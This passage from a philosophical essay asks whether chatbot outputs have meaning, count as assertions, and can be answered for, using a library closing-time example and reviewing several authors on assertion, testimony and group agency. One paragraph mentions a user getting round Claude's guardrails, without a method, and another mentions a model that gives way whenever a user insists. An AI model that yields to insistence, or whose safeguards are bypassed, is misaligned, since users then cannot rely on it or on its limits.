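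Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor, so a borrower must intend to use the name as others did. They add that borrowing could not settle which kind of bat a sentence is about, since people have used the word for both. The aardvark example shows that a new intention can break the link with earlier uses, but not that the link requires an intention, and a model has no new intention that would break it. The point about ambiguity is better, but context could help. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the model mentions bats, the question leaves little doubt about which kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that this only makes one interpretation more useful to the reader. Their best evidence is Sita's case, in which the context pointed to baseball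 and she still meant the animal. But Sita had an intention that could override the context, so her case shows little about what a sentence means when there is no such intention.

A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning although the photocopier intends nothing, and some philosophers think that a model's output gets its meaning in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the photocopy is meaningful, because it preserves what Carson meant, but they argue that models don't preserve meaning. They imagine a language with the same grammar and texts as English but very different word meanings. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. But this argument would also show that photocopies don't preserve meaning, since a photocopier would produce the same copies in either language. A different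 problem with the comparison is that the chatbot may not have been copying anyone's statement, because nobody may ever have written that this library closes at eight. In that case, its output inherited at most the meanings of the words and the rules for combining them.

If a chatbot's output is meaningless, it is puzzling that people learn so much from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the output to a trail in the sand that an ant has accidentally left in the shape of an English sentence. On their account, a reader pretends that an English speaker wrote the trail, and so gives it "ersatz meaning". The same pretence can be useful with a chatbot, because the interpretation that makes its answer relevant is often true. However, the trail resembles English by coincidence, whereas the chatbot's sentence resembles English because people wrote the texts used to train the model. The comparison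 therefore leaves out what most needs explaining, which is the connection to human writing that the chatbot's usefulness depends on.

### Content from inferential role

Another reply is that words get their meaning from their role in reasoning. To mean *and* by "and", for example, is to be disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". If a model conforms to these rules, it means *and* too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electronic AND-gate has the same structure, since its output is on only when both of its inputs are on. The pattern amounts to *and* only if A and B already have meaning.

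This is a good objection to treating words one at a time, but Brandom's *inferentialism* is about a claim's place among many others. "The library closes at eight" rules out borrowing a book there at nine, and a notice on the door could count against it. No electrical panel has comparable inferential connections. A critic could still insist that structure alone never singles out one interpretation, but Brandom does not rely on structure alone.

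Arai and Tsugawa argue that this account suits language models better than theories on which words get their meaning by standing for things. People who know that something is an apple infer that it is a fruit, without first stating that all apples are fruit. Models also learn such inferences from examples, without anyone programming in the rules. Brandom holds that a word like "it" gets its reference from earlier words. When the older language model BERT processes "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", its internal calculations connect "it" with "that" and "pig". Arai and Tsugawa also treat the bad ratings that people give a model's responses during training as sanctions, which mark those responses as ones the model ought not to have given.

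Arai and Tsugawa admit that Brandom's theory doesn't fit language models neatly. Brandom classifies words as names according to which substitutions preserve good inferences, but models don't sort words in this way. He starts from whole propositions, while a network processes continuous vectors. He also gives assertion a special place among uses of language, and it is unclear whether anything in a model corresponds to this. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models use concepts in reasoning, which is the main question for anyone applying the participation criterion.

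Arai and Tsugawa's account of truth is harder to defend. They say a model would call apples rainbow-coloured if all its training texts did. They conclude that it has access to the world only through people, and that truth for a chatbot depends on consensus between people and models. But if consensus settled what was true, people could make it true that the library closes at eight by rewarding the chatbot for saying so, even if Nadia locks the doors at five. Neither Brandom's account nor the apple example requires this view of truth. For Brandom, someone who endorses a false claim is mistaken. A child who had only those texts to learn from would also be wrong about apples, and could find out by looking at one. Arai and Tsugawa note that models which take images as well as text may fit Brandom's account better, because he counts perception among the things that give claims their content.

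One can therefore accept their comparison and reject the consensus theory. The chatbot's sentence then has content at least for the people who use it, since they can draw conclusions from it and find out whether it is true. That does not show that the chatbot grasps the content or that it put the sentence forward as true. Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* similarly turns from reference to assertion and commitment, because a model's words can refer successfully even when what it says is false.

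### Five accounts of one sentence

Philosophers have offered several accounts of what a chatbot does when it produces a sentence like the one about the library:

| Account | What the chatbot did | Who claimed that the library closes at eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assertion | Made a claim | The chatbot |
| Assertion by proxy | Conveyed a claim for someone else | The library |
| Proto-assertion | Did some of what making a claim involves | The chatbot, to a limited extent |
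| Make-believe | Supplied a sentence for a game of pretence | Nobody, except a character in the game |
| Degenerate speech act | Simulated a claim | Nobody |

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take the first account seriously. Informing people is arguably part of what chatbots are for, because people would stop using them if their answers were not true often enough. Chatbots also seem to use sentences for different purposes, so a false sentence in a short story is not an error, but the same sentence in reply to a question is. Finally, chatbots defend, explain and retract what they say much as people do. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport announcement would be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer produces the same words over the same loudspeaker. Passengers can learn their gate from either announcement, but they can also learn it from a departures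 board, which few people think asserts anything.

The *proxy* account fits the library's chatbot well. Philip Nickel, who proposed it, uses the analogy of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She makes the request, but he is responsible for it. The library put the chatbot on its website to answer questions on its behalf, so visitors can treat the answer as the library's. A German court similarly refused to treat a medical practice's chatbot as a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The account works less well if the visitor asks a general-purpose chatbot the same question. Its developer may never have heard of the library, and the visitor wants to find out when the library closes, not tell anyone.

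Williams and Bayne take a further objection from Butlin and Viebahn (2025), who argue that machines cannot make assertions of their own because nobody can sanction them in the right way. A proxy who reads out a script asserts nothing herself. A proxy with more freedom makes her own assertions about what the person she represents thinks, so she needs all the abilities of an ordinary speaker. The chatbot composes its own sentences, so it looks more like the freer proxy. Yet a sentence could commit the library even if the library neither wrote nor foresaw it, just as a letter can commit a manager who signed it without reading it. This explains how the library made a claim, but it doesn't show that the chatbot made one. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, denies that proxies solve the problem and concludes that either chatbots don't speak or we need a broader notion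 of responsibility.

Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are *proto-asserters*. When a parent asks a toddler what she did today and she says "zoo!", she has not clearly asserted that she went to the zoo, but she has done more than make a noise. Children acquire the abilities behind assertion gradually, and chatbots might have some of them in part. Others think that assertion, like promising, does not come in degrees. Even if it does, calling both the toddler and the chatbot proto-asserters doesn't tell us whether the chatbot has the abilities that taking part in giving reasons requires. Williams and Bayne accept that the two have different strengths. The toddler went to the zoo and wants her parent to know it, but she can say little about what follows from it. The chatbot can explain what an eight o'clock closing means for a visitor's evening, but it has never been to the library and may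 not want anything.

Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that chatbot sentences are literally meaningless, but people treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe. Similarly, an actor playing Brutus can use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, and its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, thought his secretary was deluded when she asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Mallory thinks she was more like someone who cries at a play. People can also learn about the real world through make-believe, as when someone learns where a town is by imagining Italy as a boot. A visitor who plays along with a library's chatbot can learn when the library closes, provided that the chatbot is reliable.

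Mallory treats pocket calculators the same way. Williams and Bayne object that this ignores a real difference between calculators and chatbots. Mallory's account also assumes that people who don't believe they are talking to an agent must be imagining one. A visitor might do neither, and read "The library closes at eight" as she would on a sign, with no thought of who wrote it.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, draws on Mallory's account but describes the output as a "degenerate speech act". Speech acts have conditions for success, so a passer-by who pronounces a couple married doesn't marry them, even if he uses the right words. In Sambrotta's view, a chatbot's sentence likewise has the form of an assertion, but there is no agent who can take on the commitment. This would hold even if a library visitor sincerely believed that the chatbot was a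 librarian. Schlangen (2025) similarly argues that only persons can assert, so chatbots produce only "loose talk".

Sambrotta rejects proto-assertion because models lack even a partial grasp of the norms of inference and instead conform to statistical patterns in how words occur together. This objection depends on what it takes to follow a rule. Sambrotta also rejects the proxy account because a typical chatbot speaks for nobody in particular, but that objection doesn't apply to the library's chatbot, which speaks for the library. So the same sentence could be the library's claim when it appears on the library's website and only a simulated claim when it comes from a general-purpose chatbot.

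### Cooperation and respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that machines cannot make assertions, and the argument does not depend on whether they have beliefs or intentions. When assertion works as it should, the speaker passes on knowledge by cooperating with the listener. Cooperation requires "discursive respect", a disposition to give the other person's aims in the conversation their proper weight and to act accordingly. In a cooperative activity, respect calls for respect in return, since otherwise one partner is taking advantage of the other. A woman who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation, but she owes a chatbot nothing if she closes the browser tab while it is replying. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot has no discursive respect for her, because otherwise she would owe it some in return. It therefore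 cannot cooperate, and so cannot assert.

A defender of machine assertion could say that chatbots make "quasi-assertions", which pass on information as assertions do but without the human attitudes. Almotahari replies that if quasi-assertions depend on cooperation, chatbots can't make them either, and that if they don't, they are a different way of passing on knowledge, perhaps more like a monkey's alarm call.

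The browser tab example supports a weaker conclusion than this. Almotahari suggests that we owe chatbots nothing because, unlike people, they cannot suffer the harm that disrespect can do. If so, a chatbot might give a user's aims their proper weight and still be owed nothing in return. Almotahari would say that a state that imposes no obligation is a different attitude. But the obligation was supposed to come from fairness, and whether we can treat something unfairly is a separate question from whether it is disposed to help us. The argument also sets a high standard for people. Almotahari accepts that very young children do not assert in this sense. A clerk who was incapable of caring about visitors, and told them the closing time only because he was paid to, might not assert either. Visitors would still hold him to what he said, and the participation criterion requires only claims of that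 sort.

Almotahari also uses the argument to raise a doubt about whether models understand sentences. Someone who could sort finished chess games into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, would not fully understand winning. Similarly, to understand what it is for a sentence to be true, one must know how to aim at truth in assertion. If models can't do this, it is hard to see how they could know what sentences mean. Almotahari presses the point against inferentialists too, since they think that grasping a sentence's inferential role is enough to grasp what would make it true. But the chess example suggests a reply. A model might choose its sentences by whether they are true without respecting its user, just as a chess program chooses its moves by whether they help it win without respecting its opponent.

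### Whether the answer depends on the theory

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton thinks that these disputes last because each side builds its own theory of language into the conditions for taking part. When a chatbot outputs "The capital of France is Paris," people can infer from the sentence that Paris is in France, and they can challenge and correct it. Leighton takes all sides to accept that the sentence has this role in reasoning, but they disagree about whether it is also *about* Paris. If that requires a speaker who intends to communicate, it is not. If it requires a causal connection with Paris, the answer depends on whether a model can inherit one from texts by people who have been there. If it requires a suitable function, the answer depends on whether a function can come from designers instead of evolution. Leighton favours the view that the sentence is about Paris if people are entitled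 to treat it that way, in a practice where evidence from the world can make them withdraw it. The library's sentence would qualify, because a visitor who found the door locked at six would have to stop relying on it.

Leighton advises starting with the common ground and adding a theory's further conditions only when they help to explain something. This advice is not entirely neutral, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is no meaning without intentions and so would not treat intentions as an optional addition. But the participation criterion already takes its theory of language from Sellars and Brandom, so anyone who accepts it has a reason to side with Leighton about content. The criterion also requires the machine to make claims, and here Leighton is less permissive. A model's sentences can function as claims in a discussion, but in Leighton's view the commitments belong to the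 people who build, deploy and use it. If so, when a library's chatbot outputs "The library closes at eight", the sentence can be true or false, and can even be the library's claim, but it is not the chatbot's claim unless the chatbot can take on the commitment.

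## Answerability: who can be held to a claim

Suppose Nadia tells a visitor the library closes at eight. He comes back at seven, finds the door locked, and complains to her the next day. She should recognize this as a challenge to what she told him. She should be able to give her reason for believing it, perhaps that she had read the sign, and she should take the claim back if the sign was out of date. The mistake should also have some consequence for her, even if he only checks the next thing she tells him.

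A speaker is *answerable* for a claim if others can properly demand that the speaker justify, correct or withdraw it. An answerable speaker must recognise a challenge, reply with reasons, withdraw the claim if the challenge succeeds, and bear some consequence for error. A chatbot can produce suitable sentences for the first three, but it is much less clear what consequence a chatbot could bear.

People sometimes hold a thing to account when it isn't fit to be held to account, as when a man shouts at a ticket machine for keeping his money. Someone may also be fit to answer for his claims but never be challenged, as with a convincing liar. And someone who is fit to answer for claims in general can be the wrong person to answer for a particular one. If Nadia's colleague had told the visitor the closing time, the visitor could ask Nadia to correct it, but not to explain why she had believed it.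 So we need to know both whether a chatbot is the right sort of thing to answer for claims and which thing made the claim.

### The testimony gap

Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady deny that any machine is the right sort of thing. Their argument in *The Testimony Gap* has three premises:

1. Asserting something means taking responsibility for it.
2. Only a morally responsible agent can take this responsibility.
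3. Machines are not morally responsible agents.

If all three are true, no machine can assert anything, and a machine's output counts as testimony only if a person vouches for it. A person *vouches* for the output of an instrument or machine by taking responsibility for it. When nobody is in a position to do this, there is a testimony gap.

The name comes from the "responsibility gap", an older worry that nobody may be to blame when a learning machine does harm. Löhr quotes an example from Andreas Matthias in which a lift that has taught itself a building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Sparrow and Flenady think the two gaps may be the same. Weapons that choose whom to kill alarm people, and a system that only tells soldiers what the targets are is no better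 if they routinely attack whatever it lists.

The first premise comes from Brandom, who thinks a speaker must be ready to defend a claim and to act on it. If someone says the house is on fire and then sits down to lunch, others can doubt that she meant it. Sparrow and Flenady add that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured, but could not stop at a red light or be responsible for failing to. Driverless cars stop at red lights, so only some systems are unable to act. An objection to machines in general has to be that they are not responsible for what they do.

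Whether the second premise is true depends on what "responsibility" means. Brandom calls the duty to give reasons a "task responsibility", meaning that the speaker has a job to do if someone challenges her. Moral responsibility is being open to praise or blame. Sparrow and Flenady connect the two by pointing out that people who make bad claims may feel shame, lose their place in later discussions or be punished for professional malpractice. A doctor who tells a patient that a lump is harmless without looking at his scan has wronged him and must also correct what she said. But a speaker can have the job without deserving blame. A mathematician who publishes a proof with an error that no careful person would have spotted must withdraw it, even though she has wronged nobody.

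People can also answer for a claim without the feelings that go with moral responsibility. A man who has never felt remorse can tell a colleague why he thinks a bridge will hold, and drop the claim when she finds a mistake in his sums. Sparrow and Flenady require only that we can *conceive* of a responsible agent feeling remorse, and we can conceive of this man feeling it. But he doesn't use his capacity for remorse when he explains his claim or withdraws it.

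Löhr offers a better reason for connecting assertion with morality. If one person tells another that the bank is open on Sundays, she owes it to that listener in particular to be right and to have a good reason for the claim. If she fails, the listener has a complaint against her that a passer-by doesn't have, which makes her failure more like breaking a promise than making a slip in a calculation. However, non-moral rules can also create duties to particular people. A chess player who makes an illegal move by accident owes it to her opponent, and not to the spectators, to take the move back. The second premise therefore still needs an argument that asserting requires more than the task.

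### Remorse, punishment and bodies

Sparrow and Flenady say that their conclusion follows no matter why machines are not moral agents, but this is doubtful. Deborah Johnson, one of the philosophers they quote, thinks computers are not moral agents partly because they do not form intentions freely. But people don't freely choose most of their beliefs either and, as Simion pointed out, they still criticise one another's beliefs and defend their own. A machine that lacks freedom might therefore be excused from blame but still have to give reasons.

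Sparrow and Flenady's own explanation is that we can hold something morally responsible only if it could conceivably feel remorse and be a fit object of punishment. It must also be conceivable that we would feel remorse for blaming it unjustly. We tell remorse from irritation by people's faces and voices. We could not do this, even in principle, with something that looked like a filing cabinet, so it would make no sense to say that it felt remorse. Punishment involves suffering, and we could not tell whether the filing cabinet was suffering either. They conclude that no amount of behaviour could establish that a machine really had such feelings, though they accept that this explanation is controversial.

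People sometimes judge remorse without seeing a face, which is a difficulty for Sparrow and Flenady's argument. A prisoner's letters over ten years might convince his victim's family that he is sorry, especially if he stops making excuses and turns down a chance to profit from the story. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the family know the writer is a human being. On that reply, the body matters because it shows what sort of creature the writer is, not because the family need it to tell remorse from irritation. The argument would then need a further reason why only a creature with such a body could feel remorse.

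Remorse also seems too much to ask of someone who was wrong about a closing time. The usual penalty for a false claim is that people trust the speaker less. Butlin and Viebahn, in *AI assertion* (2025), hold that anything capable of assertion must be open to sanctions from those it deals with. Williams and Bayne give three conditions for this: listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots meet the first condition, and that training on people's ratings might satisfy the second. Chatbots fail the third because they have no interests. Having interests would probably require them to be conscious or to care about something.

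To show why the third condition is needed, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, but it still doesn't seem to assert anything. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks much else, including the ability to explain or defend its readings. If engineers added such abilities, it would be less obvious that it asserted nothing. They also doubt that losing credibility is bad for toddlers in any robust sense, yet a toddler can learn from hearing that the animal she called a dinosaur is a rhinoceros.

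The demand that a speaker bear some consequence for error therefore has two versions. When Nadia loses the visitor's trust, the loss is unpleasant for her and also gives her a reason to check the sign next time. On the stronger version, error must be bad for the speaker. On the weaker version, a correction need only reach whatever made the claim and change what it does later. A machine could meet the weaker version without feeling anything. The stronger version may make experience a condition of answerability, in which case a theory that was supposed to leave out internal constitution would depend on it.

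### Vouching

Suppose Nadia has checked the library chatbot's answers against the official hours every morning for a year. If she tells a visitor that he can rely on it, he can treat its answers much as he would treat her word. If an answer turns out to be wrong, she cannot satisfy him by replying that the chatbot said so. That reply might excuse her, but it doesn't justify what she led him to believe, a distinction Sparrow and Flenady borrow from McDowell. To justify it, she could cite her year of checks.

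A person who vouches for a model does not have to understand how it works. According to Sparrow and Flenady, it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has found the model reliable over time. Membership of a professional association can help show that a person is qualified to vouch. They admit that this is somewhat circular, because people establish their own reliability partly by giving reasons, which also need assessing.

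Someone who vouches for a machine without being able to check it adds little support for its claims. Commenters on a proposed American rule of evidence for machine opinions raise a similar worry in U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026). One warns of validity problems "no matter what witness presents it". Holding such a person responsible may also be unfair. A hospital could make a nurse responsible for whatever its diagnostic software reports, although she never agreed to this and cannot check the reports. The hospital would then have someone to blame, but patients would have no better reason to believe the software.

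Sparrow and Flenady go too far when they describe outputs that nobody vouches for as "evidentially worthless". On Brandom's own account, a trainer can infer from a reliable parrot's squawk that something red is nearby. A visitor who has checked 100 of a chatbot's answers about opening hours and found 97 of them right can likewise infer from its answer that the library probably closes at eight. Sparrow and Flenady accept that people make such inferences, but say that those people are responsible for them. This point about responsibility identifies more accurately what the outputs lack. If a friend doubts the closing time, a visitor who heard it from Nadia can refer the friend to her, but a visitor who got it from a chatbot that nobody vouches for has to answer the friend's questions herself.

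Löhr argues that the company that sells a chatbot often can't vouch for it. He imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa, sold with a warning that it will make mistakes for about a year while it learns its owner's habits. If it orders socks instead of chocolate, Amazon owes the buyer an apology. But if it wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, or promises to turn the oven on at six and doesn't, Amazon can reply that the device isn't defective and still has to learn. Löhr would therefore rather extend responsibility to the chatbot than deny that it speaks. He thinks denying this would leave us with no words for what it is doing.

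The fact that nobody else is responsible does not show that the chatbot is. Denying that the chatbot speaks is also less strange than Löhr suggests. People say that a clock is wrong, and stop trusting it, without holding the clock responsible. Conversations with chatbots are far richer than this, but the example shows that people can criticise an output without thinking that anyone made a claim. Löhr's case does show that a company can avoid vouching for a product's answers by giving a warning. A buyer who has read the warning is in the same position as someone whose friend says "I think it closes at eight, but don't quote me on that."

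### Playing the game

The philosophers Heinrichs and Knell were more cautious in 2021. They held that artificial agents are sophisticated tools because they do not yet undertake commitments, but left open that this might change. Their examples included Amazon's book recommendations and a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as well as dermatologists did. Unlike a bookseller, the recommendation software could not discuss a novel with the customer after recommending it. Language models have removed this contrast, since a customer can argue with one about a novel. Their remaining claim is that a system must be able to understand itself as standing in normative relations to others, for example as owing the customer a reason. They conceded that nobody knows exactly which abilities this takes.

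Complexity was also important in their account. People tend to treat a network's output as a claim partly because they cannot see how the network arrived at it. For the same reason, a doctor who uses a network to diagnose a patient may be unable to answer for the result. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, replies that even extreme complexity does not prevent a system from being a rational agent. To belong in the space of reasons, an AI system only has to be able to play the game of giving and asking for reasons.

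Marchettoni seems right about complexity. Nobody understands in detail how Nadia's brain produces her answers, but the visitor can still question her. Marchettoni adds that this view reopens the debate about whether algorithms should be transparent. This might be because a doctor could ask the system for its reasons instead of inspecting its circuits. But she would still have to find out whether those reasons played any part in the diagnosis.

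Playing the game of giving and asking for reasons is harder to define. *A Defence of AI Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments* explains that, for Brandom, language users treat some inferences as correct and others as incorrect when they demand, give and accept justifications. A model that gives way whenever a user insists demands too little justification, even if it gives excellent reasons itself. So a system can do well by this standard in some respects and badly in others. Sambrotta objects that behaviour, however sophisticated, cannot show whether a model understands, because understanding in this sense depends on normative statuses that models lack.

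Some activities require only the right moves, so a computer that checkmates its opponent has won the game, whatever it is made of. Other activities also depend on who takes part, as a wedding depends on who conducts it. Marchettoni's condition is suitable if exchanging reasons is like chess, while Sambrotta's objection applies if it is like a wedding. Even the chess example is open to dispute, since Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief developer of the chess computer Deep Blue, described its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov as a contest between a player and a toolmaker. His description fits the match because the team had built the computer to win. It fits an argument with a chatbot less well, because the company that made the chatbot may have no opinion on the claim in question, such as when a library closes.

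Brandom thinks that Turing's test, in which a machine must converse well enough to pass for a person, is an appropriate test. Heinrichs and Knell were sceptical, since much conversation consists of greetings and compliments that nobody has to defend. A better test would consist entirely of claims and challenges. Passing it would show that a system could meet the first three demands of answerability, but not that a correction made any lasting difference, because that depends on what happens after the conversation ends.

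### Which thing would have to answer

Even if a chatbot can answer for claims, it is unclear what "the chatbot" refers to. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that a user sees one name and one "I", although the sentences may come from several runs of a model combined with stored memories, a developer's instructions, safety filters and search tools. "I" could refer to the model, the service, a character or a single session. Even if it does refer to something, that thing may not be able to bear responsibility.

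Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several candidates. They are looking for minds rather than answerable speakers, but they note that identity also matters for responsibility, since people are responsible only for their own actions. The most obvious candidate is the *model*, the network with its fixed weights. But the same model takes part in a huge number of conversations and can behave very differently in each. It might tell one visitor that the library closes at eight and another that it closes at five. If the model is a single speaker, on Brandom's account it is entitled to neither claim, and it must constantly contradict itself.

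The hardware is no better a candidate, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip can serve several conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin find it more plausible that the individual is a *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. The two answers about the library would then be like a disagreement between two people with the same education. David Chalmers prefers a *thread*, which can continue when the service switches to a different model mid-conversation.

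Jonathan Birch doubts that anything suitable lasts even that long. He thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. If so, a chatbot that explains its earlier answer is like a stranger reading the minutes of a meeting. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model's internal states provide a richer connection. For each token, the network computes vectors that index and encode information about it, and it draws on them when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 100 earlier positions through 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, which makes 64,000 connections. A later explanation can therefore use some of the processing behind the original claim as well as its wording, which makes it possible, but not certain, that the chatbot will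 give the reasons it actually had.

Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the possibility that a *persona*, a character such as Claude with a recognisable way of behaving, might also link separate conversations. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes that users recognise Claude from its behaviour without having settled any of these questions. But people can also recognise a newspaper's style without knowing who wrote an article, and they would need to know who wrote it to ask the writer for her sources.

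The choice of candidate matters when someone challenges a claim in a conversation that has no record of it. Suppose one morning Priya asks a general-purpose chatbot when her library closes, and it answers eight. She arrives at seven and finds the door locked. Later that evening she opens a new conversation, with no memory feature switched on, and asks the chatbot why it told her eight.

The chatbot might reply that it is sorry for its mistake. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz say that apologies express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust, whereas chatbots merely echo what people say. In the evening conversation, the chatbot has only Priya's word that it made the claim, so an apology would be odd even from a person in its position. It would do better to say that it cannot see the earlier conversation, and to check the hours. Nadia's colleague would be in a similar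 position if Priya complained to him about something Nadia had said. He could give Priya the right time, but not Nadia's reasons.

The chatbot has one advantage over the colleague. It uses the same weights that produced the morning's answer, so if Priya asks her original question again, it may make the same mistake, and she can challenge it immediately. The colleague, however, can ask Nadia. Priya could paste the morning's text into the new conversation, and the chatbot could assess the reasons in it, but it could do the same with anyone's text.

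If she goes back to the morning conversation, the chatbot can see its claim, defend it or withdraw it. But the withdrawal has no effect outside that conversation, and the next person to ask may hear that the library closes at eight. Once someone had corrected Nadia, she would stop telling visitors this. The candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | Did it produce the morning's answer? | Can it reply to Priya's challenge? | Can a correction change what others hear? |
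| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The trained model | Yes, in the morning conversation | Only through a particular conversation | Yes, if the company retrains it |
| The morning conversation | Yes | Yes, if she returns to it | No |
| The evening conversation | No | Yes, but without a record of the claim | No |
| The product and the company behind it | Yes, through its model | Yes, through staff or a new conversation | Yes, if the company acts on the complaint |

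The product looks like the best candidate in the table, but the company's staff may never have considered when this library closes, and they cannot say what led the model to its answer. The company is better placed than the morning conversation to make a correction last, but worse placed to give reasons. A human speaker can usually do both. A memory feature would bring a chatbot closer to this. Someone with severe amnesia who kept a careful diary could answer for yesterday's claims by looking them up, and a chatbot that could consult its earlier conversations could do much the same.

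Asking a chatbot cannot settle whether the instance in one conversation should answer for what happened in another. In a conversation reproduced in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), a user first got round Claude's guardrails, and Claude then described each instance of itself as a unique, one-time performance. When the user mentioned a similar conversation in another window, Claude described the two as parallel instantiations of the same patterns. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they suggest different answers to the question.

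### Whether treatment can create a knower

Brandom holds that a speaker's standing depends on how others treat her. Sparrow and Flenady repeat his example of a woman who thinks she is good at chess. Whether she has that status depends on whether the players she considers good recognise her as one of them. The status of being a rational agent also requires mutual recognition, which seems circular. If speakers are answerable because others treat them as answerable, users could make a chatbot answerable by scolding it and demanding explanations, however little thought they gave the matter. If the chatbot also met the other conditions for knowledge, it would then be a knower.

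If recognition must be mutual, a printer is not answerable even when everyone in an office blames it, because it cannot recognise anyone. A chatbot, however, may reply that the user is right and that it should have checked, which looks like recognition. Anyone who denies that this is real recognition must appeal to something other than how people treat the chatbot.

Brandom also compares the practice of giving and assessing reasons to common law, in which later judges can decide that an earlier judge was wrong. On this view, today's users might be wrong to treat chatbots as answerable, even if they all agree. But later users could be just as careless, and their judgment would be no better than today's unless some fact about chatbots could make it correct.

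The opposite mistake, failing to recognise someone who can answer for a claim, is easier to see. In the 1850s, California law barred Black people from testifying against white people in court. A Black man who had watched a robbery still knew what he had seen and was fit to answer questions about it. The court failed to acknowledge a standing he already had. He would have known what he saw even if nobody had been willing to listen, so it is not enough that Brandom could reply that the man had this standing among the family and friends who did recognise him.

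Treatment can give someone a role, but not the abilities it requires. A football club can make a woman its goalkeeper by picking her, but that won't enable her to stop shots. Treatment can, however, help develop abilities over time. Parents talk to babies as if the babies were replying, which presumably helps them learn to speak, and developers use people's ratings to shape how a model responds. But a user who scolds a chatbot gives it a role, usually without changing its weights, and so doesn't make it any better able to fill that role.

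The abilities that make something fit to be held to a claim depend partly on why people hold one another to claims. If the purpose is to find and correct errors, a system is fit if it can recognise a challenge, give the reasons it actually had and stop repeating what it has withdrawn. If the purpose is also to settle what people owe one another, as Löhr suggests, then something that cares about nothing may never be fully fit. Finding and correcting errors matters more for deciding who knows things. Priya wanted to know when the library closed. A chatbot that felt bad about its mistake would have been a better source only if it also stopped making that mistake.

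## Groups, authorship and liability

The company behind Priya's chatbot can answer for what the chatbot told her only if companies can answer for anything. People have long assumed that they can. A newspaper may report that a ministry knew about a leak, and a court may find that a bank knew its customer was laundering money. If these attributions are correct, groups can know things as well as individual people can. A ministry has no brain of its own, and few people think it has feelings beyond those of its staff.

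### Three mycologists and a vote

Suppose that Ewa, Farid and Greta keep a public agency's map of poisonous mushrooms. A walker has sent in a specimen. They have to decide whether it is a death cap (*p*), whether it grew in the city park, as the walker says (*q*), and whether both are true, in which case they will mark the park on the map. They vote as follows:

| | *p*: it is a death cap | *q*: it grew in the park | *p* and *q* |
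| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ewa | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Farid | Yes | No | No |
| Greta | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each mycologist's views are consistent. Farid thinks the walker has confused two walks, and Greta thinks the specimen is another species. But an agency that adopted every majority view would hold that the specimen is a death cap and that it grew in the park, while denying that both are true. In Brandom's terms, it could not be entitled to all three commitments.

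The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit named the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. Christian List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no voting method works for every consistent set of votes, gives members equal weight, treats all propositions alike, and always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views.

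The proof is short for a group of three. If the method treats all members alike and all propositions alike, its verdict on a proposition depends only on how many people accept it. Whenever two people accept a proposition, the third accepts its negation, and the group must accept exactly one of the two. So either the majority always wins or the minority always does. If the majority wins, the result is the inconsistent bottom row of the table. If the minority wins, the agency rejects *p* and rejects *q* but accepts that both are true, which is also inconsistent.

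A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give something up. The mycologists could vote only on *p* and *q* and infer the rest, which would put the park on the map although two of the three think no death cap came from there. A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose the mycologists will mark the park only if the fungus is also still growing there, and each of them rejects a different one of the three premises. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so the agency concludes that all three are true.

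In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group that manages its views in this way can be an agent. By their definition, an agent represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on those goals in light of its representations. Contradictory majority views couldn't guide action for long, since the agency cannot both mark the park and leave it off. To stay consistent over time, the agency has to remember what it has already said, notice when a new vote conflicts with it, and reopen one of the questions. Its view may then differ from what most of its members think, so polling them isn't a reliable way to discover it, and anyone who disagrees with it has to raise the disagreement with the agency.

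List and Pettit also think that such a group is fit to be held responsible, because it faces choices that matter, can judge the options from the evidence, and controls what it does. They favour an account on which being a person depends on what one can do, above all take on obligations and meet them, rather than on what one is made of. This resembles the independence thesis, although their main concern is responsibility, not knowledge.

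### Lackey on what groups believe

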